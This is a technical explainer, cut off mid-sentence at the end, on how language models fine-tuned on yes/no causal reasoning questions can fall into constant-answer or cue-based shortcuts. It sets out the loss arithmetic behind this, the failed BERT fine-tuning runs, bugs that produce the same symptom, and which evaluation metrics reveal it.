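# Detecting Shortcut Behaviour in Language Models Fine-Tuned on Yes/No Reasoning Tasks

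## Yes/no reasoning tasks, fine-tuning and shortcuts

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a *token*). Developers often adapt a model to one task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of the task with the correct answers attached. On yes/no questions, the fine-tuned model can get a respectable score without doing the reasoning the questions require. It may answer Yes to every question on a test where most correct answers are Yes, or rely on a feature of the wording that happens to correlate with the right answer. Both are examples of shortcut behaviour, which accuracy alone often does not reveal.

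Detecting shortcut behaviour involves two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model's answers depend on the input at all, and whether they depend on the part of the input that determines the correct answer. If the answers change from item to item, they depend on the input, but not necessarily on that part of it.

### A path question

Causal reasoning tasks make good examples because the correct answer follows mechanically from the text. Given the statements "A causes B. B causes C.", the answer to "Does A cause C?" is Yes, because A causes C through B. The answer to "Does C cause A?" is No, because causes run one way only.

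Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, generated training items of this sort by the hundred thousand. Each has a premise (the causal statements), a hypothesis (the question) and a label (Yes or No). The premise describes a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. A path question asks whether some route leads from one node to another. The causal reasoning papers call the task "transitivity", after the axiom that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. (The axiom does not hold for every causal system, and Vashishtha and colleagues restrict themselves to a class of models where it does.)

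The node names are random strings, as in "Mhb causes iqB. iqB causes G. Does G cause iqB?", so world knowledge doesn't help. In *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, Deshmukh and Gupta (2026) label the questions without human judgement, using a search program that follows the arrows from the first node in the question and returns Yes if it reaches the second.

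A long premise does not always require a long chain of reasoning. In one sample item from Vashishtha and colleagues, the premise has fifteen nodes in a row, but the question is whether the first causes the second, which the opening sentence already states. A model could answer correctly by matching strings.

### D-separation

The other task in these papers concerns d-separation, a criterion that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It determines from the graph alone whether one variable can provide information about another once the values of certain other variables are known.

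In the earlier example, A causes B and B causes C. If nothing else is known, learning A gives information about C, so the answer to "Are A and C d-separated?" is No. Once B is known, learning A gives no further information about C, because A affects C only through B. The answer to "Are A and C d-separated given {B}?" is therefore Yes.

If one arrow is reversed, so that the premise reads "A causes B. C causes B.", both answers flip. A and C are now independent causes of B, and they are d-separated only when B is unknown. For example, a lamp may stay dark because the bulb has failed or because the power is off. The two faults are unrelated, but for someone looking at a dark lamp, finding the bulb broken makes a power cut less likely. UCLA's *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2000) calls this "explaining away".

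The general rule looks at every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and at a set Z of known nodes. Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the path contains a chain (→ M →) or a fork (← M →) whose middle node M belongs to Z;
- the path contains a collider (→ M ←), and neither M nor any node downstream of M belongs to Z.

A set of nodes Z d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them. D-separation is attractive to test designers because reversing a single statement can reverse the correct answer while leaving the text almost the same.

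### From scores to an answer

After reading the question, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. Only two of these matter here, $z_Y$ for "Yes" and $z_N$ for "No". The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_Y}}{e^{z_Y}+e^{z_N}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_Y-z_N)}}$$

The evaluator then takes the more likely answer. That answer is Yes whether the logits for Yes and No are 2.0 and 1.0, which makes P(Yes) about 0.73, or 1.1 and 1.0, which makes it about 0.52.

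So the answer depends only on the sign of the difference between the logits, not its size. A model could give P(Yes) = 0.95 whenever the correct answer is Yes and 0.60 whenever it is No. It would then answer Yes to every question, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. A model's probabilities can therefore depend on the input even when its answers do not.

### What fine-tuning changes

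Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of general text. Each training example pairs a context, here the premise with its question, with a target, the word Yes or No. Training changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many small steps, each meant to lower a measure of error called the loss.

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a one-token answer it is

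$$-\log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{premise, hypothesis})$$

averaged over the examples. In words, it is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. If the correct answer had probability 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 (with natural logarithms); at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Confident mistakes cost the most.

This formula does not depend on how the model arrived at its probability. A model that traces the arrows and a model that uses a regularity in the wording receive the same loss if they output the same probabilities. If one answer is more common, a model can lower its loss somewhat by learning the overall share of Yes answers and ignoring the questions.

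Many experiments do not train all the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the pretrained weights as they are and training a small addition to them. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Where the model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted model computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. These matrices are long and thin. If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers; with a rank of 8, $B$ is 1,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, which makes 16,000 numbers to train. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the pretrained one, including any leaning it already had towards Yes or No. After training, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes, the addition can simply go into the original matrix, and the model runs at its old speed.

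LoRA saves memory but does not by itself change the standard training objective, which *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) describes as cross-entropy against the correct answers. Nothing about the method gives reason to expect protection from shortcuts. Whether such a small addition makes them more likely is an empirical question.

### Two kinds of shortcut

Machine learning researchers already had several names for this sort of failure, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", when Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described it in general terms in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test items drawn from the same distribution as the training items but fails on items built differently. In their toy example, the task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star is at the top right or bottom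 left, and every moon is in one of the other two corners. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position therefore give the same answer for every picture, so a model's score on such pictures can't show which rule it uses.

Path questions allow a similar shortcut. Suppose every premise is a forward chain written in order, such as "A causes B. B causes C. C causes D." Each node then causes all those after it, so a model can answer every question correctly without tracing any arrows. It only needs the order rule, which is to answer Yes if the first node in the question appears earlier in the premise than the second.

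For yes/no tasks, it is useful to define a shortcut slightly more broadly, as any rule that predicts the labels in a given dataset without the reasoning the task's designers intended. The simplest is to give the same answer to all or nearly all inputs. This beats chance only when the labels are uneven. If 80% of the correct answers are Yes, always answering Yes scores 80%. If half are, it scores 50%, and the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues would class it as a failed rule rather than a shortcut. A cue-based shortcut gives answers that vary with the input but follow a surface feature, such as the order of the names, the number of premises or the presence of the word "not".

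The table applies a constant Yes and the order rule to five path questions.

| Premise and question | Correct answer | Constant Yes | Order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B. B causes C. Does A cause C? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A causes B. B causes C. Does C cause A? | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| B causes C. A causes B. Does A cause C? | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) |
| A causes B. C causes B. Does A cause C? | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
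| A causes B. C causes D. Does A cause D? | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |

The two rules need different tests. Counting the answers on a test with a fair number of No items reveals the constant Yes rule. Counting does not reveal the order rule, which gives one Yes and one No on the first two rows, both correct. Thousands more items of that kind would only add to its correct answers. Changing how the premises are written or how the graph is built exposes the order rule, as in the last three rows.

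### What "reasoning" can mean in a test

For testing purposes, "genuine reasoning", as opposed to a shortcut, can simply mean that the model's answers follow the premises, changing when a change to the input should alter the answer and staying the same when it should not.

The answer to a path question should stay the same when the nodes are renamed, the statements are shuffled, or statements about unconnected nodes are added. For example, if A causes B and B causes C, adding "X causes Y" doesn't change whether there is a path from A to C. The answer should flip when the only link between the two nodes is deleted, or when the nodes are swapped in a question whose answer was Yes. Reversing an arrow changes the correct answer only in some cases, so the test designer has to recompute the label each time.

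Both halves of the criterion are necessary. A model that always gives the same answer passes every test where the answer should stay the same. Geirhos and colleagues similarly distinguish between invariance that a designer wants, such as recognising an object anywhere in a picture, and "excessive invariance", where the model ignores evidence that should affect its answer. A model that flips its answer after every edit would pass the tests where the answer should change, but fail those that only rename the nodes.

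Vashishtha and colleagues designed their test sets with this problem in mind. They train on chains of three to six nodes and test on longer chains, longer names, shuffled statements, reversed chains and branching graphs. Deshmukh and Gupta add premises with irrelevant chains, and questions about two nodes that no path connects.

This is a standard for behaviour, so it does not require the model to follow the steps a person would. A finite set of changes can also always miss a cue that survives all of them. Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology, where researchers have often mistaken a simple trick for a sophisticated ability. The rule is not to credit a model with such an ability if a shortcut explains the result well enough. That seems the right default here, though the tester must then think of the shortcuts worth ruling out.

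### "Collapse" in two senses

Deshmukh and Gupta call the constant answer "model collapse". Readers who know that phrase will probably expect the meaning used by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which is a decline over generations of models. Each model trains on text produced by the previous one, and rare kinds of content gradually disappear. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict, but all eight concern models that train on generated data. A constant answer can appear without such training, in a single round of fine-tuning in which every label is correct.

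Deshmukh and Gupta's description of collapse differs from their formal criterion. They describe collapse as a state in which the model's probabilities for Yes and No no longer depend on the input, but they count a model as collapsed if more than 95% of its answers on a test set are the same. The model described earlier, with P(Yes) at 0.95 or 0.60, meets the criterion but doesn't fit the description.

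A model that makes no mistakes can also meet the criterion for collapse. If 96% of the correct answers in a test set are Yes, a perfect reasoner answers Yes 96% of the time and counts as collapsed. Deshmukh and Gupta list another sign of collapse, which is that predictions stay the same when the graph changes. This sign would distinguish the perfect reasoner from a collapsed model, provided that some of the changes alter the correct answer.

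## How fine-tuning produces a constant answer

A model can learn to give a constant answer even when the labels and the training code are correct. If it ignores the question, it can reduce cross-entropy, the usual training loss, only to a certain value. Training tends to reach that value early, and some runs never get below it.

### The best constant prediction

Suppose a model gives Yes the same probability $q$ on every item, and let $p$ be the Yes share, the fraction of items whose correct answer is Yes. The penalty is $-\ln q$ on a Yes item and $-\ln(1-q)$ on a No item, so the average loss is

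$$L(q) = -p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{p}{q}+\frac{1-p}{1-q}=0$$

Multiplying out gives $q(1-p)=p(1-q)$, so $q=p$. The loss rises on either side of that point. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "optimal constant solution" and gives the same result for any number of classes, with the best constant prediction matching the label shares in the training data. For two classes, its loss is $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, the entropy of the labels, which measures how hard they are to guess without seeing the input.

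When $p=0.2$, the best constant is P(Yes) = 0.2, with a loss of about 0.50. Setting $q=0.5$ gives a loss of 0.69, and near-certainty of No ($q=0.01$) gives 0.93, because the loss on the Yes items is so large. So training with cross-entropy doesn't make a model that ignores the question certain of No. Its answer is constant because the evaluator always takes the more likely option, which is No. If the evaluator instead sampled each answer from the model's probabilities, the same model would say Yes to about one question in five, and a count of its answers would look normal even though they had nothing to do with the questions.

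With $p=0.5$, the best constant prediction is P(Yes) = 0.5, which gives a loss of about 0.69. Yes and No are then tied, and any small offset breaks the tie. If the logit for Yes is on average 0.02 higher than the logit for No, and this gap varies by only 0.01 from item to item, P(Yes) stays near 0.505 and the model answers Yes to everything. A model trained on balanced data can therefore still give a constant answer, but it is harder to predict which one.

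The offset may predate the fine-tuning. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes models that favour a single label without any fine-tuning. When sorting news items under the arbitrary labels north, south, east and west, several of them leaned towards "west" in every condition. The direction of the offset can also vary between runs. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) trains classifiers on text representations from language models and finds that those that end up predicting a single class do not all predict the same one.

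A common precaution is to weight the rarer class more heavily in the loss. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) does this in a LoRA run that classifies test questions as accepted or rejected, to discourage the model from defaulting to the majority class. In the formula above, if $p=0.2$, weights inversely proportional to class frequency are 2.5 for Yes items and 0.625 for No items, and the average loss becomes $-\tfrac12\ln q-\tfrac12\ln(1-q)$. The best constant moves from 0.2 to 0.5, which removes the pull towards No, but a model that ignores the question now has the same average loss as it would on balanced data.

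### Why training gets there first

Let $d=z_Y-z_N$ be the difference between the two logits, and let $y$ be 1 if the correct answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. For one item, the derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is P(Yes) − $y$. If a change to the weights raises $d$ equally on all items, the average gradient along that change is $q-p$, where $q$ is the model's average P(Yes) and $p$ is the fraction of items whose correct answer is Yes. While $q$ differs from $p$, training therefore shifts $d$ in the same direction on average, whatever the questions are about. Once $q=p$, this average gradient is zero, and the model can reduce the loss further only by using features of the input that correlate with the label.

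On some tasks, such as the d-separation examples from the previous section, no simple feature predicts the answer. The premise contains "A causes B" and then either "B causes C" or "C causes B", and the value of B is either known or unknown. The last column gives the derivative when the model outputs its best constant, P(Yes) = 0.5.

| Second statement | B known? | Are A and C d-separated? | P(Yes) − y |
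|---|---|---|---|
| B causes C | no | No | +0.5 |
| B causes C | yes | Yes | −0.5 |
| C causes B | no | Yes | −0.5 |
| C causes B | yes | No | +0.5 |

The two rows with "B causes C" cancel, as do the two with "C causes B". The rows also cancel when grouped by whether B is known. A model that uses either feature separately gets no gradient from these four rows, although the two features together determine the answer. This is the smallest case of the parity problem, also called exclusive-or.

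Path questions are easier to learn, but the signal weakens as the chain gets longer. Suppose a chain has $n$ arrows, each pointing forward or backward with equal chance, and the question is whether the first node causes the last. The answer is Yes only if all $n$ arrows point forward. The covariance between the direction of any one arrow and the label is $2^{-(n+1)}$, which is 1/8 for two arrows and 1/64 for five. With five arrows, only one item in 32 is a Yes item, so the best constant prediction already has a loss of about 0.14, which leaves little room for improvement.

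These calculations treat the model as reading only one feature at a time. A pretrained language model already has many combinations of features in its internal states, so its gradient is unlikely to be exactly zero, but it can still be small compared with the push on the offset and the noise between batches. The easy way off the plateau may also be to learn the wrong rule. If every chain in the training data points forward, a model can stop giving a constant answer by adopting the order rule.

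There is direct evidence that networks learn the class share first, though it comes from networks much simpler than language models. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, trained linear networks and convolutional image classifiers on a task with nested categories. Early in training, the outputs changed by the same amount for every input, and the average output almost reached the best constant. The outputs began to differ between inputs only after that.

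For linear networks with a bias term (an adjustable number added to the output regardless of the input), they prove that this order is unavoidable. Such a network learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs fastest. A bias term acts as an input that is always on, so it strengthens whatever all the examples have in common, which on the output side is the average label. Inputs that resemble one another can have the same effect even without a bias term. Yes/no prompts are very similar to one another. Every path question contains "Does", "cause" and a question mark, and a model could use any of these to add a constant offset to its output.

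In Rubruck and colleagues' experiments, the networks gave a constant answer before learning the task. A run ends at that stage only if it has too few steps, its learning rate has decayed to almost nothing, or gradients never reach the parts of the model that would have to change.

### The loss plateau

The sign to look for is a training loss that falls to the entropy of the Yes share and then stays flat.

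| Yes share in training (p) | Loss of the best constant | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | a tie, which any offset breaks |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | No |

A loss of 0.20 would be good on balanced data, but on data with 5% Yes items a model can reach it while ignoring the question. A loss curve therefore means little without $H(p)$ for the data the model was actually trained on. Filtering can change that data without anyone noticing. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used LoRA to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to state its confidence in its answers. The planned protocol excluded the 893 of 2,000 items on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and it gave a negative result. The paper's post hoc diagnosis was that the remaining targets had too little variety.

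Fine-tuning code can also log the loss in a way that hides the plateau. If the target consists of the answer and an end-of-text marker, and the loss on the marker soon falls to zero, the logged average on balanced data settles at 0.35 instead of 0.69. If the average includes the prompt tokens, the answer may contribute too little to notice. Logging the loss on the answer token separately avoids both problems.

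Even when the loss is logged correctly, a plateau at the level of the best constant prediction doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing useful. An overconfident model that has learned something can have the same average loss, since a few confident mistakes cancel out many small gains. It is probably more common for a model to beat the best constant prediction and still give the same answer every time. Suppose 20% of the correct answers are Yes, and a model gives P(Yes) = 0.4 on a third of the items and 0.1 on the rest, both matching the true frequencies. Its loss is 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the best constant prediction, so it has learned something from the input. It still answers No every time, because neither probability reaches one half. The loss needs to be read together with the spread of the logit difference across items. A spread near zero means that the model has hardly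 used the input.

### The failed BERT runs

Researchers encountered this kind of failure well before anyone fine-tuned chat models on causal graphs. To fine-tune BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, developers add an output layer with random starting weights. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four two-class tasks, including RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Within each task, they varied only the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. On each of the three smaller datasets, they ran all 625 combinations of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 training orders.

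Some of the runs on those three datasets ended close to the score of always giving the more common label, though Dodge and colleagues do not say how many. On RTE and on a paraphrase task, the distribution of scores had two peaks, one for the runs that learned and one for those that did not. The failures often showed early. On a grammar task, they were recognizable halfway through the first of three passes over the data.

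Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned BERT on RTE 50 times with the optimiser that was standard for BERT at the time. 48% of the runs had an accuracy below 55%, which is close to guessing.

The diagnosis comes mainly from Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. They count a run as failed if its final accuracy is no better than the majority baseline, the accuracy achieved by always giving the more common answer. In the failed RTE runs, the training loss stayed near 0.69 throughout, so these models had not even fitted their training examples. In these runs, gradients reached the top layers but almost vanished in the lower ones. By the end of training, gradients in a successful run were nearly a hundred times larger than in a failed one.

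Tests did not support two popular explanations for the failed runs: that fine-tuning had erased what BERT learned in pretraining, and that the datasets were too small. The top layers did lose some of their language ability, but successful runs showed a milder version of the same damage. Since the failed models had never learned the new task, the damage looked more like a consequence of failure than its cause. The failures on small datasets came from too few training steps rather than too few examples. When Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples, failures became more common. But when they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, only one run failed on the grammar task and none failed on the other two.

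Both groups attribute much of the problem to a correction missing from the optimiser. Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into weight updates, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero, and the second grows much more slowly, so early updates are too large unless a correction scales them down. BERT's version of Adam omitted this correction. With the usual settings, that makes the tenth update about 6.5 times too large, before accounting for any gradual warm-up of the learning rate. When Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three, mean accuracy on RTE over 25 runs rose from 50.9% to 67.3%.

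The old recipe's average score on RTE is below the 53% that a constant majority answer would get. A run that always gave the less common answer would score about 47%, so a mix of runs that always gave one answer and runs that always gave the other would fit the average fairly well. This is a guess, because neither Dodge and colleagues nor Mosbach and colleagues report how often each failed run gave each answer, and a model that answered at random would score about the same.

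Later papers often discard such runs. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), for example, filters out runs at or near the majority level and averages over five successful ones. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it removes the runs that would show how common a constant answer is.

### Single answers after LoRA tuning

The BERT figures do not apply directly to LoRA, because BERT's new output layer starts with random weights, while a LoRA-tuned language model normally uses its existing output layer.

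Recent evidence on LoRA is mixed and rather thin. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026) used it to tune eight language models to rate cybersecurity incidents as high, medium or low. About 68% of the items in both the training and test sets were "low". The derivation predicts that a model with weak evidence would answer "low" nearly every time, because its probabilities would stay close to the class shares and it would pick the likeliest answer. The tuned models reached F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.58. F1 combines the share of a class's items that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. A model that always answered "low" would score about 0.27 if F1 is a plain average over the three classes, but about 0.55 if the average is weighted by class size. The reported scores therefore do not settle whether the models gave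 a near-constant answer, which would require a count of their answers.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) provides clearer evidence. None of the 29 LoRA runs it reports, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe, gave a constant answer. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 84.6%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so any constant answer scores 50%. In the one setting with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, LoRA varied more, from 77.7% to 84.6% across ten random seeds, compared with 84.1% to 85.2% for full fine-tuning.

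Deshmukh and Gupta tuned two Gemma models with cross-entropy alone, and both count as collapsed by their criterion. Without the loss curves or the share of Yes answers in the training data, it is hard to say whether the models stopped at the plateau. A Hugging Face forum post titled *LLM predicting only 1 class after fine-tuning* describes a Llama 2 model that gave every sentence the same label after LoRA tuning on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. A single post cannot show how often this happens, and a bug might explain the result.

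Models fine-tuned with LoRA sometimes, but not always, give a constant answer, and these results do not isolate LoRA as the cause.

### Reverting to a constant on unfamiliar inputs

A model can also use the input properly on items like those it trained on but give a constant answer on other items. Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, using test inputs that differed from the training inputs to varying degrees. They measured the difference by training a small classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The more easily the classifier did so, the closer the main model's predictions tended to be to the constant prediction that best fit its training data.

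Kang and colleagues attribute the constant answer to how the network processes unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs produce internal activity that lines up with the directions the weights have learned to amplify. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed parts of the network, such as the bias terms, dominate the output. When the researchers replaced the signal at a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the constant with the lowest average training loss.

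This suggests that if a model learns a yes/no task on chains of three to six nodes, with 80% of the answers No, its signal will fade on chains of fifteen nodes, P(Yes) will drift towards 0.2, and it will answer No to everything. The training loss would look fine, as would the answers on a test set of short chains, so the tester has to count answers separately for each test set to find the problem. If the model is reverting in this way, its average P(Yes) on the unfamiliar items should approach the Yes share of the training data, whatever the Yes share of the test set.

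It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Seven of the eight datasets consist of images. The eighth is a set of Amazon reviews, from which Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift stronger. The model was probably less sure of these reviews, which by itself would move the predictions towards the class shares. They also found that images altered to fool a classifier produced a larger signal instead of a smaller one. So did photographs of faces with speckled noise in a model trained to estimate age, perhaps because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input that contains a strong cue may therefore produce a confident answer and no reversion.

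### Reinforcement learning with a right/wrong reward

Some developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model generates an answer, often after written reasoning, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then updates the weights to make rewarded answers more likely.

If the model says Yes with probability $q$ whatever the question, its expected reward is

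$$R(q)=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

The expected reward is a straight line in $q$ with slope $2p-1$. Training with cross-entropy settles at $q=p$, but the expected reward is highest at $q=0$ or $q=1$ unless the slope is zero. With $p=0.2$ the slope is −0.6, so training pushes $q$ to 0, where the model always answers No and the expected reward is 0.8. Sampling its answers then shows no variation. With $p=0.5$ the slope is zero, and the expected reward is 0.5 for every $q$.

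Once a model gives the same answer to every question, a popular family of training methods, of which group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the best known, makes it hard for the model to stop. The model generates a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the answers in a group are the same, their rewards are also the same, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient, apart from any separate penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This holds even if the written reasoning differs, as long as the final answers agree.

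If the model answers Yes with probability $q$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both a Yes and a No is $1-q^G-(1-q)^G$. For groups of eight, this is over 99% at $q=0.5$, about 34% at $q=0.05$ and under 8% at $q=0.01$. If Yes is the correct answer to 20% of questions, then at $q=0.01$ only about 1.5% of groups would contain a correct Yes to reward, while about 6% would contain a wrong Yes to penalise. Unless the model already has some way of telling the two kinds of question apart, training would on balance make Yes even rarer.

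This is arithmetic about an idealised model, not a measurement. If a real model can already solve some of the questions, training can reinforce that ability, which is better than a constant answer, and the model may never come close to answering the same way every time. An average reward that levels off at the majority baseline and a growing share of groups in which every advantage is zero would together show that a run is heading towards a constant answer.

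### Bugs that look the same

It makes sense to rule out coding errors, which are fairly common, before attributing a constant answer to any of these causes. Deshmukh and Gupta blame implementation errors for the failure of the first version of their method.

| Bug | How it gives one answer | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label tokens | The evaluator compares "Yes" and "No" when the model produces " Yes" and " No" with a leading space, which are different tokens | Print the most likely next tokens for a few items, and check that the two being compared hold nearly all the probability |
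| Masked loss | The code excludes the answer from the loss, so training never touches it | Decode the tokens that count towards the loss, and check that the answer is among them |
| Truncated input | The code cuts long inputs to a fixed length and drops the question or the deciding statement | Decode the longest items after truncation, and compare the answers on short and long items |
| Faulty parser | The parser files everything without "yes" under No, or finds "no" inside "node" | Count outputs that name neither label as a third category, and read a sample by hand |
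| Adapter not loaded | The evaluator runs the original model without the LoRA weights | Compare the logits with those of the untuned model, since identical values mean that the adapter has no effect |

The loss can also go wrong in the opposite direction. The code in the Hugging Face post computes it over the whole text, including the instructions, so only one word in several dozen is the label. Training can then lower the loss for a long time by improving the model's predictions of the instructions. This may be what went wrong in that post, and it is easy to check.

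Wang and colleagues avoided truncation by reserving room for the prompt and the answer, adding a 10% margin because models split text into tokens differently, and discarding 310 incidents that were still too long. Parser failures are easy to underestimate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, an untuned model with 8 billion parameters named neither label in 0.01% of its answers on one set of prompts and in 12% on another. The paper scores such answers as wrong. A parser that counted them as No would have created an apparent answer bias that differed in size between the test sets.

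One test covers several of these bugs. The test is to train the model on 20 items, ten Yes and ten No, until the loss on the answer is close to zero, and then run the same items through the full evaluation. A model of any reasonable size can memorise 20 answers, so if the loss doesn't fall, the fault is in the training code or, as in the failed BERT runs, in the optimiser settings. If the loss falls but the evaluation still returns a single answer, the fault is in the evaluation. The 20 items should include the longest ones in the dataset, because a test on short items alone can miss truncation.

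## Why accuracy hides a constant answer, and which scores reveal it

Accuracy is an average of two numbers that can be far apart. Yes-accuracy is the share of Yes items that a model answers correctly, and No-accuracy is the same share for No items. If $p$ is the Yes share of the test set, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\times\text{Yes-accuracy}+(1-p)\times\text{No-accuracy}$$

A model that always answers Yes has a Yes-accuracy of 1 and a No-accuracy of 0, so its accuracy is $p$, the share of questions whose correct answer is Yes. A model that always answers No has an accuracy of $1-p$. The larger of these two values is the majority baseline, and an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without it.

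### A constant answer in a published benchmark

In *DyVal*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked language models True/False path questions about randomly generated graphs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 64%, 54%, 54% and 52% on graphs of 7, 10, 15 and 20 nodes. These look like the scores of a mediocre reasoner that does worse on larger graphs.

The researchers then generated test sets with equal numbers of True and False items. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered True to every question and scored 50% at all four sizes, while GPT-4 scored between 72% and 85%. The earlier decline from 64% to 52% may therefore be due almost entirely to a falling share of True items, though this probably isn't the full explanation. On the unbalanced 20-node sets, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy ranged from 49% to 59% depending on the order in which the prompt described the nodes. A model that always answered True would show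 such a gap only if the sets had quite different shares of True items.

The model could improve on its constant answer. With three solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy on 20-node graphs rose from 49% to 82%. After fine-tuning on smaller graphs, its accuracy reached 97%.

Llama2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta, scored higher on harder problems because it answered more of them. Its accuracy rose from 22–27% on the smallest graphs to 37–39% on 15-node graphs, while its share of True answers rose from 40% to 60%. It hardly ever answered False, and almost all the rest of its outputs contained no usable answer. This seems better described as a constant answer with frequent non-responses than as random guessing, the term Zhu and colleagues use.

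Opposite answering patterns can also produce the same accuracy. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, had models judge statements as True, False or Unknown, with Unknown correct for half of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 50.00% under two different prompts. With a prompt that suggested an answer, it got every Unknown item right and every other item wrong. With a prompt that included examples, it got 99.38% of the True and False items right but 0.63% of the Unknown ones.

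### Three models on one test

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the correct answer is Yes for 150 of them. One model always answers No, another tosses a coin, and a third is a weak reasoner that gets 70% of the Yes questions and 80% of the No questions right. The table shows their confusion matrices, with Yes as the positive class and average results for the coin.

| Model | True positives (TP) | False negatives (FN) | True negatives (TN) | False positives (FP) | Accuracy |
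|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always No | 0 | 150 | 850 | 0 | 0.850 |
| Coin | 75 | 75 | 425 | 425 | 0.500 |
| Weak reasoner | 105 | 45 | 680 | 170 | 0.785 |

The weak reasoner is less accurate than the model that always answers No, even though only the weak reasoner's answers depend on the questions. Compared with that model, it gains one correct answer for each Yes item it identifies and loses one for each No item it mistakes for a Yes. So a model beats "always No" only if more than half of its Yes answers are correct. For the weak reasoner, 105 of 275 are. To beat "always No" with the same accuracy on Yes items, it would need about 88% accuracy on No items.

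The next table gives other scores for the same test, including those of a model that always answers Yes.

| Score | Formula | Always Yes | Always No | Coin | Weak reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.15 | undefined | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Recall (Yes-accuracy) | TP / (TP + FN) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.26 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of F1 for Yes and F1 for No | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
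| Balanced accuracy | (Yes-accuracy + No-accuracy) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | Yes-accuracy + No-accuracy − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Floor | lower of Yes-accuracy and No-accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| MCC | see below | undefined (0 by convention) | undefined (0 by convention) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

### Precision, recall and F1

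Recall is another name for Yes-accuracy, so a model can get perfect recall by always answering Yes. Precision is the share of Yes answers that are correct. For a model that always answers Yes, precision equals $p$, which is high when Yes is often the correct answer.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "always Yes", these are $p$ and 1, which gives

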